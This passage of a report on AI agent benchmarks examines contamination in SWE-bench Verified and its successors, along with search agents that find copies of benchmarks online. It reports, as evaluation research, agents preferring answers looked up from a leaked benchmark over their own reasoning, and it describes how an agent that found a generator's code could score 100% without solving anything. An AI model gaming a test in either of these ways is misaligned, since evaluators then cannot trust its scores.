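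The averages are small, but the individual results vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, more than it raised the model's SearchQA score. Xi and colleagues attribute this to a skill that both tasks use. The untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

Training on one environment can also lower a model's score on another. The larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after it was trained on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same kind of training. The smaller model's ALFWorld score did fall, from 13.19 to 4.50.

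Training carried over to harder tasks in a familiar environment far better than to a new interface. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the larger model solved them before training. After that model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder and have new rules, but they keep the same interface, so they don't test how well agents adapt to a new one, which caused most of the difficulty in Xi and colleagues' study.

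Both models date from 2024, and larger ones may transfer more of what they learn. Training in all five environments, either one after another or on a mixture, also helped, and the models did well in each. But Xi and colleagues left no environment out of this training, so the results don't show how the models would do in a sixth.

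## Software and search agents tested on problems whose answers are public

SWE-bench, the best-known test of software agents, uses real bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, so the answers were online before the benchmark existed. Search agents may also find answers during the test if they come across a copy of the benchmark while looking for information.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

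Each SWE-bench task starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code. It never sees the tests that decide whether it passes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and are rerun to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

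One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The maintainers' fix, which the benchmark uses as its reference solution, added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI then had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, and in August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that the engineers considered fair. The research group Epoch AI describes these 500 as mostly simple bugs in well-known projects.

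### Fixes that models could recite

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the solutions in training, and many of the tests reject correct fixes.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, reference fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

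All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, along with the four lines of code below it that the fix had removed.

GPT-5.2 received part of the title of the Django login issue and reproduced exactly the two lines that the fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but the model put the lines in the wrong place. The maintainers had put them after code that looks for the username under another label, such as "email". GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so its version would reject logins that supply an email address instead of a username. A model that has memorised the text of a fix may therefore still need to understand the code to apply it correctly.

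These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall.

OpenAI's evidence that exposure helped is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new setting, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the information wasn't in the issue. If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. Recall may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where it is harder to notice.

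### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
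| The tests check for things the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

Faulty tests can increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. Suppose 84 of 100 tasks are fair and the other 16 require a detail that can't be worked out without seeing the fix. Model A has never seen the tasks. It solves 80 of the fair ones and none of the others, so it scores 80%. Model B solves 74 of the fair ones and 8 of the others, for which it has memorised the missing detail, so it scores 82%. Model B ranks higher, although model A is better at fixing bugs. Removing the 16 faulty tasks would reverse the ranking,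 though recall could still inflate scores on the remaining 84.

Faulty tests can also produce a score gap without any contamination. If a model solves 80% of fair tasks and no faulty ones, it scores 67% on a benchmark with 16% faulty tasks and 56% on one with 30%. Someone who ignored test quality might mistake the 11-point gap for memorisation.

Other tests are too weak to reject incomplete fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and rescored the top 30 agents. One agent using Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74.2% to 56.8%, while an agent using Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell less, from 75.0% to 64.2%, and moved up from eighth place to second. Such a drop doesn't show whether a model had seen the tasks before, because a model can write incomplete fixes either way.

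### Guessing the file without seeing the code

A more direct test for recall is to withhold the information an agent would need to solve the task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the name of a project and the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed to change.

| Source of the issues | Number of tasks | Correct file named |
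|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas | 245 | Below 53% |

The ranking stayed the same when Liang and colleagues left out issues that mentioned a file path or an import statement. They conclude that models have memorised both particular tasks and patterns in the 12 projects.

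An experienced Django developer could often name the right file too, so doing so is not necessarily a sign of a memorised answer. The comparison with newer issues from the same projects partly controls for this knowledge. But engineers selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. The seven other projects may also have more files or less predictable file names. Liang and colleagues report the average number of files for SWE-bench Verified but not for those seven projects.

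In another test, models were given the code just before each edited passage and asked to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This is stronger evidence of recall, because the models had no description of the bug. But some fixes are short enough to guess, and without the same test on newer issues we can't tell how many matches were guesses.

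### Issues that appeared later

Many researchers try to avoid contamination by using issues that are newer than the model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, collected 1,319 tasks from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 projects. With the same harness and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

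Unfamiliar projects explain little of this 24-point drop. The agent solved only 23.0% of the 216 new tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, compared with 18.9% of the rest. This four-point difference could be due to chance.

The new tasks may simply be harder. The agent solved 48% of tasks whose reference fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of tasks whose fix involved three or more files or over 100 lines. The average fix changed 3.3 files and 103 lines. The two sets also contain different mixes of projects, and the new set has no Django tasks. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to compare results on tasks from the same projects with fixes of similar size.

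Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have learned fixes for the new issues from early 2024 but probably not for those from 2025. Its success rate showed no clear trend over this period, which suggests that having a fix in the public code history helped little. The Verified tasks could still be an exception, because people have copied and discussed them far more than ordinary bug fixes.

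Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, compare the date of each issue with the release date of each model and mark scores that contamination could affect. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3, running each five times:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Issues from March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |

The update improved the score on the public benchmark but not on the new issues, as one would expect if the developers had overfitted it to the benchmark. However, the difference between the two versions on the new issues has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the update could really have improved performance there by two or three points too.

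Collecting new tasks quickly also makes it harder to check them. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests are fair, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

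### Private projects in SWE-bench Pro

Benchmark designers can also use code that the public has never seen. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 come from projects held back from the public set, and 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups. The leading models scored considerably lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified, but Scale AI had also made the tasks harder and more varied, so the drop does not measure contamination.

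In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it questioned models, it had found fewer and milder signs of recall there than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. It then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. In one broken task, the instructions show a line of text that starts with one space, but the tests require two.

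OpenAI also reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. They considered weak tests the main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks, so the model must also have passed some tasks with tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirement, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered the fix. Researchers looking for contamination could start with these tasks.

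### Rewriting the issue

Rewriting an existing task avoids comparing different bugs. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to resemble the short, casual requests that people send to coding agents. The average solve rate across seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points.

The short requests change the familiar wording and also leave out information, and either could cause this drop. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects with four of the models. When they changed only the style and kept all the information, scores on bug fixes didn't change on average, and scores on feature requests fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. When they removed the description of what the program should do, scores on bug fixes fell by 8.0 points. Most or all of the original drop therefore came from missing information rather than from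 the models' dependence on familiar wording.

The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench* also rewrote issues as realistic user requests. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each issue at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any drop in scores. Even changing only the wording is a limited test for contamination, because the agent still sees the original code and can recognise the project from it.

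### Rewriting the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code as well. Their program renames files, functions and classes, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent works with the new names, and the program translates its commands back before running them. Chen and colleagues also reordered the code within files and rewrote passages near the bug. They ran the tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

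| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

As in RealSWE, rewording the issue made little difference. Changing the names had the largest effect of any single change, and agents spent most of their extra steps finding their way around the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix.

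New names may also make the task harder for an agent that has memorised nothing. A programmer can infer from "Query" that the code has to do with database queries, while "Ledger" is misleading. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the changes and 19 without. This suggests that the changes don't make unfamiliar tasks much harder, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the changes. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which could be missed because of chance variation.

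Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, the models may have known the project but not the fix. The benchmark should count knowledge of Django if the agent will work on Django, but the score on disguised code is probably a better guide for a company with private code.

### When search agents find the benchmark

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often solution contamination occurred with three search agents from Perplexity. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

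Han and colleagues at Scale AI recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface", the name of a site where researchers share datasets, and a short form of the benchmark's name. The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In some logs, an agent explicitly preferred the answer it had found to the one it had worked out.

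This method misses copies on other sites and copies with unexpected names. It can also raise false alarms, because it detects Humanity's Last Exam by searching for "hle", which occurs in words such as "athlete". The rates apply only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face.

Comparing contaminated questions with the others doesn't reliably show the effect of lookup, because the two groups may not be equally hard. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%, and this comparison showed an effect on GPQA for one of the agents.

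If the 15% means percentage points, lookup on Hugging Face raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point (15 × 3.4% ≈ 0.5). The full effect of lookup may be larger, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark. This could mean that newer pages on other sites also contained answers. But those pages can also contain legitimate information, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop was due to leaked answers.

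### When new values defeat lookup

Whether redrawn values defeat lookup depends on what the agent finds:

| What the agent finds online | What it can do with a newly drawn problem |
|---|---|
| The old answer | Nothing, if the new answer is different |
| A worked solution | Follow the same steps with the new values |
| The generator's code | Run the answer rule and get the new answer directly |
| A published list that includes the new instance | Copy the answer |

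An agent that finds the generator can score 100% without solving anything, no matter how many new seeds the evaluators use. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the answer rule private, or by blocking the generator's web page and checking the logs for copies. An agent that follows a worked solution with new values is still counted as successful, as is one that applies a recalled method.

Defeating lookup in software tasks requires changing the required behaviour as well as the names, because an agent can otherwise adapt the published fix by translating the names. For example, a variant of the Django login task could also require the function to stop early when the username is an empty string. The published fix checks only for a missing username, so an agent that copied it would fail. The variant's author would have to add the new requirement to both the issue and the tests, or the variant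 would have the same fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

Many factual questions can't be parameterised, because if an author changed a fact such as a scientist's date of birth, the web would not support the new answer. MemoReason avoids this problem by giving the agent a closed collection of invented documents. For future work, Han and colleagues propose asking questions whose answers change over time. An old copy of the benchmark would then contain outdated answers, but the evaluators would have to keep their own answers up to date.
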